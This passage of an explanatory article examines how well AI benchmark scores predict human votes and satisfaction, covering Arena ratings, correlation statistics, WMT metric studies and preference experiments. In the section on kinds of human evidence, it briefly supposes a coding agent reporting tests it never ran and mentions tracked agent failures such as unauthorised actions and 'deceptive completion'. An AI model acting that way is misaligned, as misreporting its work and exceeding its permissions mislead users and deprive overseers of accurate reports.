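# How well AI benchmark scores predict human preference and user satisfaction

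## What it means for a benchmark to predict human judgement

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as exam questions or programming tasks, with a rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a language model, and buyers use them to choose between models. Many buyers mainly want to know whether people will like using the model, which exam questions don't measure directly. Researchers test how well benchmark scores predict this by comparing them with people's judgements of the same models. They call this meta-evaluation, the evaluation of an evaluation method.

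Benchmark scores and human votes can rank models in opposite orders, as they did for two models from autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 points on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. On Arena (2026), a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, Argon ranked second among 427 models on 22 November, with a rating of 1,520. Astra, which joined the ranking on 11 September according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), was outside the top fifteen, so its rating was at most 1,493. Both organisations ran the two models at the same effort settings, so a difference in settings does not explain the reversal.

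In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that Astra also scored highest, at 166 points, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Epoch AI gave the older Claude Opus 4.6 about 156 points, yet Arena's voters ranked Opus 4.6 seventh. Subject matter probably explains part of the difference. Arena presents this ranking as a test of everyday chat, while coding and science make up half the weight of the Intelligence Index, so both rankings could be accurate about what they measure.

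### What goes into a benchmark score

In the simplest case a benchmark score is an average. If model m earns s(m, i) on item i, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its score on n items is

S(m) = [s(m, 1) + s(m, 2) + … + s(m, n)] / n

A benchmark's items may be short questions, like the 1,000 in HLE-Diamond, or long tasks, like the 70 scientific ones in Terminal-Bench-Science. Scoring rules also vary. Some benchmarks compare answers with a key, while others use an automated judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. FrontierCode 2.0 scores a model's change to a software project by whether the project's maintainer would accept it.

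An index score also depends on the weights its makers choose. One component of the Intelligence Index is a set of 40 hard physics questions with a weight of 10%. If each answer is either right or wrong, one more correct answer adds 2.5 percentage points on that set and a quarter of a point to the index. The components and weights also change over time. In June the heaviest component, at 20%, was a test of office work called GDPval-AA (Artificial Analysis, 2026); the October version omits it. The index therefore reflects its makers' opinion about which abilities matter, and users may weigh those abilities differently.

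### Four kinds of human evidence

A benchmark's criterion is the outcome it is meant to predict. Researchers have used at least four kinds of criterion, and these are less interchangeable than the phrase "human judgement" suggests.

Arena collects pairwise votes, in which a visitor enters a prompt, reads two answers and picks one without knowing which models wrote them. A vote doesn't measure how good either answer was, since the visitor may be choosing the better of two poor ones. Separating similar models also takes many votes. In *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a September 2026 ranking published by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, one model's rating had a margin of error of 5 points either way after 27,189 votes, and another's had a margin of 4 points after 72,099.

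With a rating scale, each person judges a single system. In *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), 776 people each talked for ten minutes with one of seven voice assistants, then rated overall satisfaction, speech understanding, naturalness, response quality and task effectiveness on six-point scales. Here too, benchmark scores and user ratings differed. Qwen3-Omni scored 0.575 on a large set of audio benchmarks, while GPT-4o-mini, with separate components for hearing and speaking, scored 0.498. Average satisfaction was 4.21 for Qwen3-Omni and 4.51 for GPT-4o-mini, but this gap of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.19, so it could be due to chance. The difference is clearer for GPT-4o-audio-preview, which had the same benchmark score as Qwen3-Omni but an average satisfaction of 4.98.

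A third kind of evidence is what people do while using a product. Since June 2026, Arena has ranked models that carry out multi-step tasks by signals such as file downloads, expressions of disapproval and retries. Users don't have to fill in a form, but the signals have to be interpreted, which is easy to get wrong. Arena's first measure of "steerability" counted how often a model fixed a mistake right after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, while one that got things right the first time earned none. Arena changed the formula in September.

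The final measure is task success, which does not depend on the user's opinion. In some of the conversations that Gan and colleagues staged, the assistant had to book a flight or manage a calendar, and software checked whether it had reached the goal.

These criteria can conflict. Somebody who asks when a treaty took effect usually doesn't know the answer, and may vote for a confident wrong date over a hesitant right one. A coding agent can satisfy a user by reporting tests it never ran, and the user finds out only when the program fails, long after giving the rating. Arena now publishes a separate index, begun in October 2026, for failures such as unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion". Participants in the voice study had some protection against being misled because the screen showed them whether the assistant was making progress on its task, but many users of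 real products can rely only on what the assistant tells them.

Conversely, an assistant can do the job and still annoy people by being slow or long-winded. Gan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between satisfaction and perceived task effectiveness, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship. The two are closely related, but a benchmark that predicted one perfectly would still miss part of the other.

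### Predictive validity, for models and for answers

Psychologists who design tests use the term "predictive validity" for how well a score predicts a separately measured criterion, such as how well an entrance exam predicts candidates' later grades. A score's predictive validity depends on the criterion, the people and the models being studied. The Intelligence Index, for example, might predict success at programming work very well but votes on everyday chat rather badly.

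Anyone who claims that a score is valid should also specify whether it agrees with people at the model level, on how whole models rank, or at the answer level, on which of two particular answers is better. An invented example shows how weakly the two kinds of agreement are related. Suppose models A and B each answer ten prompts. Users choose the better answer to each prompt, and two automatic scores, X and Y, are also used to choose.

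| Prompts | Users prefer | Score X is higher for | Score Y is higher for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A | A | A |
| 4 | A | B | A |
| 5–6 | A | B | B |
| 7–9 | B | A | B |
| 10 | B | B | B |
| Wins for A | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Matches with users | – | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Score X puts A ahead by six wins to four, the same margin as the users' choices, but it matches those choices on only four of the ten prompts, which is worse than tossing a coin. The totals agree because its errors in A's favour and in B's favour cancel out. Score Y matches the users on eight prompts but puts B first, because both its errors go against A and the users' preference for A is narrow.

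Whether a benchmark needs to predict human judgement of whole models or of individual answers depends on how it is used. A company choosing one model for its customer service needs the benchmark to rank models correctly, and errors on individual answers don't matter if they average out. A developer who uses scores to pick the best of several draft answers, or to reward individual answers during training, needs the scores to match human judgement of each answer, and a high correlation across models does not show that they do.

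### From votes to ratings

Votes come in pairs, but a ranking needs one number per model. Arena obtains it from the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each model i a strength θᵢ and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two strengths. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, write it with the logistic function:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

The chance of losing is one minus this. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of a win:

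P / (1 − P) = e^(θᵢ − θⱼ)

A difference in strength is therefore the logarithm of the odds. Only differences count, so the zero point is arbitrary, and so is the unit. Rating lists usually follow a convention from chess in which 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. With ratings R on that scale the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them, because 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) is about 0.64. With a 400-point gap, it should win 91%.

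By the same arithmetic, Argon's lead of at least 27 points over Astra in the opening case means it should win at least 54% of the votes in a direct contest. The top model on Arena's list was only 34 points ahead of the model in fifteenth place, so it should win about 55% of the votes between them. A large difference in rank can therefore reflect a preference that a single user would hardly notice.

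Fitting the model means finding the ratings that make the full set of observed votes most probable. The formula can include extra terms for influences other than quality. Arena includes one for bias towards the answer on the left, and style control uses the same method to adjust for the length and formatting of answers.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A beats B at odds of two to one and B beats C at three to one, A must beat C at six to one, so there can be no cycle in which C beats A. Tang and colleagues tested this on about 1.5 million votes over 129 models, collected when the site was called Chatbot Arena, and rejected the model with a p-value of 0.001. With so many votes, however, a test can detect quite small departures, and this one appears to make little practical difference. When they predicted each vote from the earlier ones, using a single rating for each model gave an average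 error of 0.6607 (on a logarithmic measure where guessing 50% every time gives 0.693). Keeping a separate win rate for every pair of models, which allows for cycles, was marginally worse, at 0.6619.

News reports often call Arena's numbers Elo ratings, after the chess system of Arpad Elo. Elo uses the same formula for the expected result p but corrects the ratings after every game instead of fitting all games at once:

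new θᵢ = old θᵢ + η(o − p)
new θⱼ = old θⱼ − η(o − p)

Here o is 1 if i won, 0 if it lost and ½ for a draw, and η sets the size of the step. With a step of 32 points and a favourite that leads by 100 points, a win raises the favourite's rating by only 11.5 points, because it was expected, while a loss lowers it by 20.5. Elo ratings therefore depend on the order of the games, and recent games count for more. This suits chess players, who improve and decline, but is less useful for a model that stays the same, because an early vote is as informative as a late one.

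Tang and colleagues explain that Elo ratings approach the Bradley–Terry fit as the number of games grows and the update steps shrink. Both methods then rank models by average win rate if every pair is equally likely to meet. If some pairs meet far more often than others and the votes do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, both can misorder models no matter how many votes are collected.

### Why cheap substitutes are attractive

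Human evidence costs money each time, because a new model would need new conversations. Gan and colleagues paid 776 people between $2.75 and $4 each for ten to thirteen minutes, a total of about $2,100 to $3,100 before recruitment fees and staff time. That gave them about 111 conversations per model, too few to distinguish between some of the seven assistants.

Benchmarks are easier to repeat, but a full run is no longer cheap either. For the same study, running some 16,000 audio items on 18 models took about 1,520 hours of graphics-processor time and $2,400 in fees for commercial models. The Decoder put the cost of a complete run of the Intelligence Index at $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8. Costs vary widely between models. In June, Artificial Analysis divided the total cost of a run by the number of tasks and got an average of $3.25 per task for Fable 5 and $0.04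 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that in November, on a newer set of tasks, Gemini 4 Neon cost $6.44 and took about 21 minutes per task.

Developers pay such bills many times. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) counts 40 language benchmarks in the Qwen3.5 release and 43 in the Kimi K2.5 release, and points out that these published scores are a small fraction of the evaluations a team runs during development. Teams repeatedly test intermediate versions of a model to decide which to keep. Testing twenty versions at the price of the Opus 4.8 run would cost nearly $100,000.

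Researchers can save effort by using a benchmark in place of a human study, and save more by using only a small selection of the benchmark's items. But a selection that closely reproduces the full benchmark's ranking will also reproduce that ranking's disagreements with users.

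## What a correlation between scores and human ratings can show

Gan and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.85 between their audio benchmarks and their participants' satisfaction, where 0 would mean no linear relationship. This gives the benchmarks some support, but the study covered only seven voice assistants, and a different seven could have given a very different correlation.

### Four measures on seven models

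The table gives each assistant's average benchmark score and its average satisfaction rating on the six-point scale.

| Assistant | Benchmark score | Satisfaction | Rank by score | Rank by satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 0.575 | 4.982 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.589 | 4.664 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.498 | 4.509 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.575 | 4.211 | 2.5 | 4 |
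| Voxtral Small | 0.507 | 3.982 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview | 0.466 | 3.685 | 6 | 6 |
| Ultravox | 0.384 | 3.342 | 7 | 7 |

Pearson's r combines each model's distance from the average score, xᵢ − x̄, with its distance from the average rating, yᵢ − ȳ:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

A model that is above average on both measures, or below average on both, adds to the numerator. A model that is above average on only one subtracts from it, as GPT-4o-mini does here. For the seven assistants the result is

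r = 0.2160 / √(0.03257 × 1.9712) = 0.85

Ultravox is far below average on both measures and supplies 0.1106 of the 0.2160 in the numerator, slightly more than the other six together.

Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to ranks, so the size of the gaps between models doesn't affect it. Tied models each get the average of the ranks they occupy, so two assistants have rank 2.5 by score. The ranks in the table give ρ = 22.5 / √(27.5 × 28) = 0.81. A common textbook shortcut, 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, is exact only without ties.

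Kendall's τ counts pairs of models. Seven models form 21 pairs. In 17 of them the assistant with the higher score also has the higher satisfaction, in three the order is reversed, and in one the scores are equal. The version called τ-b allows for ties:

τ-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + Tₓ)(C + D + Tᵧ)]

C is the number of pairs in the same order on the benchmark and the rating, D is the number in opposite order, Tₓ is the number tied only on the benchmark, and Tᵧ is the number tied only on the rating. Here τ-b = (17 − 3) / √(21 × 20) = 0.68. The tie exists only because the published scores stop at three decimals. A fourth decimal could break it, and τ would then be 0.71 or 0.62, depending on which of the two assistants scored higher.

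Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the benchmark puts in the same order as people do. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025), a study of translation metrics, checks whether the difference in benchmark scores has the same sign as the difference in human ratings, so a pair tied on only one of the two counts as an error. By that rule the accuracy is 17 out of 21, or 81%. Leaving out the tied pair gives 17 out of 20, or 85%. Without ties, τ equals twice the accuracy minus one, so a τ of 0.70 and an accuracy of 85% describe the same result, though a reader comparing two studies could easily think the benchmark with 85% is better.

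Pairwise accuracy is the easiest of these to apply to a purchase, since it estimates how often people prefer the assistant with the higher benchmark score. However, it treats all errors alike, and the three reversed pairs differ considerably. Gemini 2.5 Flash led GPT-4o-audio-preview by only 0.014 on the benchmark but trailed it by 0.32 in satisfaction, about 2.2 standard errors. Voxtral led GPT-4o-mini by 0.009 and trailed it by 0.53, about 2.9 standard errors. In both cases participants clearly preferred one assistant, although the two had nearly equal benchmark scores. The difference in satisfaction between the third pair, Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o-mini, could be due to chance. Of the 21 pairs, 16 differ in satisfaction by more than 1.96 standard errors, and the benchmark orders 13 of those correctly.

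### How much seven models can show

A confidence interval for r usually relies on a transformation devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher, because r cannot exceed 1 and its errors are therefore lopsided:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.85 across seven assistants, Fisher's z is 1.26, with a standard error of 0.5. The 95% interval for z runs from about 0.28 to 2.24, which corresponds to correlations from 0.27 to 0.98. The benchmark could therefore predict satisfaction almost perfectly or rather poorly. The interval may even be too narrow, because it treats the seven assistants as a random sample. Gan and colleagues chose them to cover different designs and sizes, and three of the seven come from OpenAI.

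Researchers often test only whether the correlation differs from zero. The smallest Pearson correlation that passes the usual two-sided 5% test depends heavily on the number of models.

| Number of models | Smallest significant r |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 |

For Spearman's ρ with ten models, the significance threshold is slightly higher, about 0.65. The voice result is significant with seven models (p is about 0.015), but leaving out Ultravox lowers r to 0.72, below the threshold for six models, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.97.

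If scores and ratings are unrelated and normally distributed, the probability density of their correlation r across n models is proportional to (1 − r²)^((n − 4)/2). With four models, the exponent is zero, so every value of r from −1 to 1 is equally likely. A correlation above 0.9 then occurs by chance in one comparison out of twenty, as does one below −0.9. Someone who tests twenty benchmarks unrelated to the ratings on four models should expect, on average, to find one with a correlation above 0.9. Using more models makes such high correlations less likely to occur by chance, but testing many benchmarks still produces false discoveries. If none of the 40 tasks in the voice study were related to satisfaction, about two would still pass the 0.75 threshold in one direction or the other.

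Translation researchers have seen such swings in real data. Since 2007 WMT, an annual machine-translation conference, has compared human judgements of competing translation systems with automatic metrics, which are formulas or models that score translations, often by comparing them with a human translation. The best known, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences the two translations share. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) used data from the 2019 conference to calculate correlations for groups of four neighbouring systems in the human ranking. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was about 1 for the systems ranked two to five and about −1 for those ranked one to four, although the two groups differ by only one system.

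A correlation near zero from a few systems is equally hard to interpret. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition for AI agents that ranked teams once on public tasks and again on hidden ones. On one track, with 13 entries, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was −0.13. Its 95% interval, from about −0.64 to 0.45, is too wide to establish that the public ranking failed to predict the hidden one, and Patel and colleagues call the result only suggestive. On another track, with 20 entries, the correlation was 0.69.

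### Noise in scores and ratings

Random error in either measure pulls the observed correlation towards zero. The size of the effect depends on each measure's reliability, R, which is the share of the variance between models that reflects real differences instead of measurement error:

observed r = true r × √(R_score × R_rating)

Suppose the true satisfaction levels of a group of models have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and each model's average rating has a standard error of 0.2. The reliability of the ratings is then 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.69. If the benchmark has a reliability of 0.9, a perfect correlation between true benchmark performance and true satisfaction will appear as an observed correlation of √(0.9 × 0.69) = 0.79. With four times as many raters, the standard error falls to 0.1, the reliability of the ratings rises to 0.9, and the observed correlation rises to 0.90.

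A low correlation may therefore reflect too few raters, and readers can use the formula to check whether it does. In the voice study, the standard errors of the seven average ratings are about 0.13 points, and the ratings range from 3.34 to 4.98. Error accounts for only about 5% of the variance between them, and correcting for it would raise the correlation from 0.85 to about 0.88. The benchmark average covers some 16,000 items, so its noise is probably small too. More conversations with the same seven assistants would hardly have changed the correlation, though including more assistants might have.

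### The range of quality

A correlation also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose satisfaction rises by 0.2 points for every 10 points on a benchmark, and everything else about the models scatters their ratings with a standard deviation of 0.2. In a group whose benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the scores account for a spread of 0.4 in the ratings, and r = 0.4 / √(0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.89. In a group of similar models, with a standard deviation of 5 points, that spread is 0.1, and r = 0.1 / √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.45, even though each benchmark point adds the same amount of satisfaction in both groups. Buyers usually choose among a few similar models, so a correlation from a wide group will overstate how useful the benchmark is to them.

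In the extreme case, one or two very bad systems produce the whole correlation. The 2019 WMT data for English to German covered 22 systems, two of them far worse than the rest. The metric YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the source text without using a human translation, had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings. When Mathur and colleagues removed the two outliers, it fell to −0.01, so YiSi-2 scores were no guide to which of the other 20 systems were better. With the outliers included, BLEU looked almost as good as ESIM, a metric that uses a trained neural network, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. Without them, BLEU fell to 0.81 and ESIM only to 0.93.

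An outlier can also lower a correlation. For English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one poor system, and its correlation was −0.77 with that system and 0.13 without it. Dropping the system hides a serious mistake by the metric, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers. They also define outliers by human ratings alone, because a system with an unusual combination of score and rating may be just the kind of error that a study should find. Their rule measures distance from the median in robust units:

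distance = (s − median(s)) / [1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)]

A system counts as an outlier if this distance exceeds 2.5 in either direction. For the seven voice assistants, the median rating is 4.211 and Ultravox's distance is −1.3, well within the limit. Ultravox should therefore be included, and 0.85 is the right figure to report for this group. But a buyer choosing among the better assistants should expect weaker agreement between scores and ratings.

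Correlations among a few similar systems are unstable, whether those systems are good or bad. The 2019 organisers found that for seven of 18 language pairs, correlations fell towards zero or below when they kept only the best systems, which suggested that metrics fail on good translations. Mathur and colleagues held the number of systems constant and found no consistent trend with quality. They concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to show whether metrics do worse on good translations.

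### Comparing pairs of systems

Problems like these led WMT to change its official measure several times. It began with Spearman's ρ, which heavily penalises a metric for putting nearly equal systems in the wrong order. In 2014 it adopted Pearson's r, which penalises such errors less but is sensitive to outliers. In 2021 it moved from correlation to pairwise accuracy (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026, *Mind Which Bird You Favour*). One terrible system among 22 appears in only 21 of the 231 pairs, so it can no longer dominate the result.

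Pairwise accuracy shares a weakness with Spearman's ρ: reversing two nearly equal systems costs as much as reversing a good one and a bad one. Since 2024 WMT has therefore used *soft* pairwise accuracy. For each pair it calculates two p-values, one from the human ratings and one from the metric's scores. A p-value near 0 means that the first system is clearly ahead, one near 1 that the second is, and 0.5 that there is no sign of a difference. The pair then earns

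1 − |p_human − p_metric|

and the final score is the average over all pairs. If the human ratings give 0.45 and the metric 0.55, ordinary accuracy records an error, while the soft version gives 0.90, since neither side shows a real difference. If the values are 0.01 and 0.99, the soft version gives only 0.02.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to 48 metrics and automated judges, with around 20 translation systems for each language pair. It also reported ordinary pairwise accuracy, which never differed from the soft measure by more than 0.033. But the soft measure separated the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups, compared with 10 for ordinary pairwise accuracy.

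Lavie and colleagues' results also show how much model-level and answer-level agreement can differ. Across 14 language pairs, GPT-4.1 used as a judge had the highest average agreement with human ratings on which system was better, at 0.849, compared with 0.770 for BLEU. But GPT-4.1 scored 0.489 and BLEU 0.543 on which of several translations of the same passage was better. The best method on passages, at 0.558, was YiSi-1, an older metric that compares a translation's meaning with that of a human translation. Lavie and colleagues call this reversal surprising and do not have a full explanation. The test passages were unusually long and difficult that year, and each language pair had fewer of them.

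A control metric that used only the source text, not the translation, scored 0.509 on whole systems. The baseline for pairwise measures is therefore about 0.5, not 0, so GPT-4.1's 0.849 is less impressive than a Pearson correlation of 0.849 would be.

The latest round took place in Budapest in October 2026. The title of the organisers' findings paper, listed in the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26*, describes compact open models as competitive evaluators. WMT (2026) also introduced a test closer to a practical decision, in which the metric must identify passages that are free of errors and could be published without a human check. A metric can rank systems well and still fail this test, for example by rating every passage too generously.

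### General progress across generations

Comparing pairs does not protect against a hidden common cause. Newer models tend to have higher benchmark scores, and they may also be more pleasant to use for unrelated reasons, such as a better tone or faster answers. In a study that mixes old and new models, the two improvements will be correlated even if neither contributes to the other. Here is an invented example with two models from each of three years.

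| Model | Year | Benchmark score | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 50 | 3.6 |
| B | 2024 | 54 | 3.4 |
| C | 2025 | 60 | 4.1 |
| D | 2025 | 64 | 3.9 |
| E | 2026 | 70 | 4.6 |
| F | 2026 | 74 | 4.4 |

Pearson's r is 0.89 and pairwise accuracy is 80%. But within each year, users are less satisfied with the model that has the higher score, so anyone who used this benchmark to choose between that year's two models would choose the wrong one. Subtracting each year's average score and average rating removes the trend they share across years, and the correlation becomes −1.

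Researchers can make the same check with real data if they include several models per generation, though each generation provides only a small sample. A correlation that still holds within a generation is much better evidence for buyers, because they rarely choose between this year's model and one from two years ago.

Mixing different types of system can instead lower the correlation. The BLEU formula has hardly changed since 2002, but Mathur and colleagues note that its correlation with human ratings for English and German changed every year from 2006 to 2016. They suggest that the correlation was low up to 2012 because systems built on hand-written rules produced good translations but tended to get low BLEU scores. It improved as these systems fell behind and dropped out of the competition. A benchmark validated on one type of model may therefore need to be validated again when another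 type appears.

### Gains in score and gains in preference

A correlation across existing models doesn't show what will happen if a developer raises one model's score, which is what developers usually want to know, because it doesn't involve changing any of the models. The straight line that best fits the seven voice assistants rises by 0.066 satisfaction points for each 0.01 of benchmark score, which would suggest that a gain of 0.05 adds 0.33 points. But the benchmark score is the average of scores on 40 equally weighted tasks. Suppose Voxtral's developer trained it on four tasks that its users never need and raised each of those scores by 0.5. The average would rise by 4 × 0.5 / 40 = 0.05, and satisfaction might not change at all. Adding this version to the study as an eighth model would lower the correlation only from 0.85 to 0.79, so the problem would be hard to detect from the correlation.

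Something similar appears to have happened in translation, where some developers now train their systems to score well on particular metrics. Lavie and colleagues repeated their analysis using only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22, a metric that learned from human ratings, improved from 0.709 to 0.770. chrF, which compares character sequences and is an unlikely target for tuning, barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.786. The change of systems could have affected the metrics for other reasons, but the largest improvements were mainly among the metrics developers are most likely to use in training. Lavie and colleagues warn developers not to evaluate a system with a metric used in any part of its training.

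Small gains are unreliable even without such tuning. Mathur and colleagues compared differences in metric scores with human judgements for 1,362 pairs of systems. Published papers typically reported improvements of one or two BLEU points, but human raters saw a real improvement only about half the time when scores differed by that much. When the difference was 3 to 5 points, raters still judged about a quarter of the pairs to be of similar quality. Checking with a second metric was of limited help, because more than half of each metric's errors were common to all five metrics tested.

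A statistical test on the scores can show that two systems' scores differ, but not that people would rate the systems differently. In the 2025 data, a BLEU difference of 0.87 points gave 80% confidence that the difference in BLEU was statistically significant, but it took a difference of 3.0 points to give the same confidence that human ratings would also differ significantly. With GPT-4.1 as a judge, the thresholds were 1.5 and 6.1 points. A developer can therefore be fairly sure that a new version scores higher and still have little reason to think that people will notice.

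## Studies with recruited raters

Researchers who recruit paid raters can choose who judges the models and how, and can collect as many ratings as they can afford. They may still test only a few models. For *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,104 raters to judge four models.

### Four models and 160 benchmark scores

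The four models were chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Schaeffer and colleagues chose them because they differed in little except size and were among the leading freely available chat models at the time, though newer models have since surpassed them.

Raters compared each Llama 2 model with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 conversations of 3 to 15 turns. These covered factual questions, writing, code, advice, safety and other uses. At least three people judged each comparison on a scale from 1 (strong preference for Llama 2) to 7 (strong preference for GPT-3.5). Other people had held the longer conversations, so the ratings measure readers' preferences rather than users' satisfaction with their own experience.

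The researchers averaged the human ratings by topic, which gave 55 ratings per model. They also ran the four models on standard benchmarks, such as the multiple-choice exams of MMLU and the programming tasks of HumanEval, and got 160 scores per model, counting each exam subject separately. Pairing every benchmark score with every human rating gave 8,800 correlations.

Most of these correlations were strongly positive. But models with higher benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings for safety and for two kinds of adversarial conversation, which tested for harmful and dishonest answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that safety benchmarks may be poor. Ratings for language assistance and open question answering showed no relation to most benchmarks. This surprised the researchers, because some of their benchmarks consist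 of open questions.

### What four models can support

Larger models usually score higher on benchmarks. If people also prefer their answers, nearly every benchmark will correlate with nearly every rating, whatever the benchmark tests. The study is reasonable evidence that people preferred the higher-scoring models within one family. But buyers usually choose between models from different developers. Those models also differ in tone, answer length and willingness to answer, and the study has no data on such choices.

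Individual correlations are even less informative. With only four models, about 16 of 160 benchmarks unrelated to a rating would have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues call it promising that every kind of rating correlated with some benchmarks, but random numbers would probably give the same result. In their ranking of benchmarks, a nutrition exam and a word-sorting task had some of the highest average correlations, but four models are too few to show whether the content of these tests had anything to do with it.

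The safety results could also be partly due to chance. A rating unrelated to size would put four models in exactly the reverse order of size one time in 24, or about twice in 55 ratings. But all three reversed categories concern safety, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. The results at least give buyers who care about safety a reason not to assume that a high score on general benchmarks is a good sign.

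Schaeffer and colleagues also looked for a simpler structure in the table of 8,800 correlations. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into independent patterns and gives each pattern a size, its singular value. Only three singular values were above zero, which they interpret as evidence of three underlying dimensions of performance. But with only four models, the table cannot have more than three nonzero singular values, and random scores would also give three. Pearson's r depends only on how each model's score differs from the average, and the four differences must sum to zero, so any three determine the fourth. The same limit applies to Spearman's ρ, because ranks also have a fixed average.

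The researchers also tried to predict human ratings with linear regression, which multiplies each benchmark score by a weight and adds up the results. They fitted about 150 weights using data from three of the four models, predicted the human ratings of the fourth, and repeated this until each model had been left out once. Most predictions were close to the actual ratings.

Three models cannot determine 150 weights, because infinitely many sets of weights fit three ratings exactly. The predictions can still be accurate, for a reason that has little to do with the benchmarks. Suppose that on every benchmark the 34-billion-parameter model scores halfway between the 13-billion and 70-billion models. If x is a model's list of scores, w the list of weights and y the rating, any weights that fit the other two models exactly will give

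w · x₃₄ = w · (x₁₃ + x₇₀)/2 = (y₁₃ + y₇₀)/2

The predicted rating is halfway between the other two, whatever the weights are. It will be accurate if ratings rise steadily with size, even if the benchmarks test nothing that people care about. A prediction from the number of parameters alone might be just as accurate, but the paper does not include that comparison. Leaving out the smallest or the largest model is a harder test, because the regression must predict beyond the range of the other models, but there are only two such cases.

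Schaeffer and colleagues warn against over-interpreting the regression because the sample is small and the true relationship may not be linear. They draw no strong conclusions about which benchmarks matter most, and they recommend collecting data on more models. These cautions fit the evidence better than the abstract's description of benchmarks as "surprisingly reliable predictors of human preferences".

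### Prolific's HUMAINE study

Later research has covered many more models. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe HUMAINE, a ranking that their employer, Prolific, produces from the judgements of people it recruits. In the study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, the participant picked a winner or declared a tie on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, trust and safety, and overall. The median conversation had six turns, and Prolific paid participants £9 an hour.

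Because ties are common, Petrova and colleagues used an extension of the Bradley–Terry model with three outcomes:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z
P(tie) = ν / Z
P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z, where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

Here η is model A's advantage for a particular rater. It combines the general difference in strength between the models with adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The parameter ν sets how common ties are and has a separate value for each of the five questions. Raters declared a tie in about 10% of cases when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% for trust and safety. Everyday conversations often give people no reason to compare models on safety, so this kind of study is a weak test of it.

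Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Petrova and colleagues note that it ranked only 13th on HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University. The difference is large, but it concerns one model, and the paper does not report a correlation between the two rankings. The conversations also differed in content from most benchmarks, as 71.5% were requests for information and only 2.4% were for technical assistance.

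Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a report from June 2026, extends the study to 51 models, 23,707 people and 50,769 votes with an overall winner. Prolific has a commercial interest in the results because it sells access to people, and a finding that software cannot predict people's choices helps that business. Its *Beyond Technical Evals* promotes the company's participant pool alongside the ranking, and its *Product Updates* advertises filters for finding specialists in AI annotation. Prolific also withholds the conversations to stop developers from tuning models to them, so outsiders cannot fully repeat its prediction experiments.

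### The limit on predicting a single vote

Prolific tried to predict from the conversation alone which of two models a participant would choose. It measured features such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, added quality scores from an automated judge, and trained a predictor on the participants' votes. The predictor was right about 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Tuning it changed the result by less than half a percentage point. A version that used numerical summaries of the text's meaning reached only about 59%, probably because these capture the topic better than the quality of the answers.

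Three more ambitious attempts also failed to improve on 66%:

- An automated judge read both answers and predicted the winner directly, in some runs with the rater's earlier explanations to guide it. Accuracy changed by about one point.
- A statistical model sorted raters into hidden groups with different preferences, which gave no improvement.
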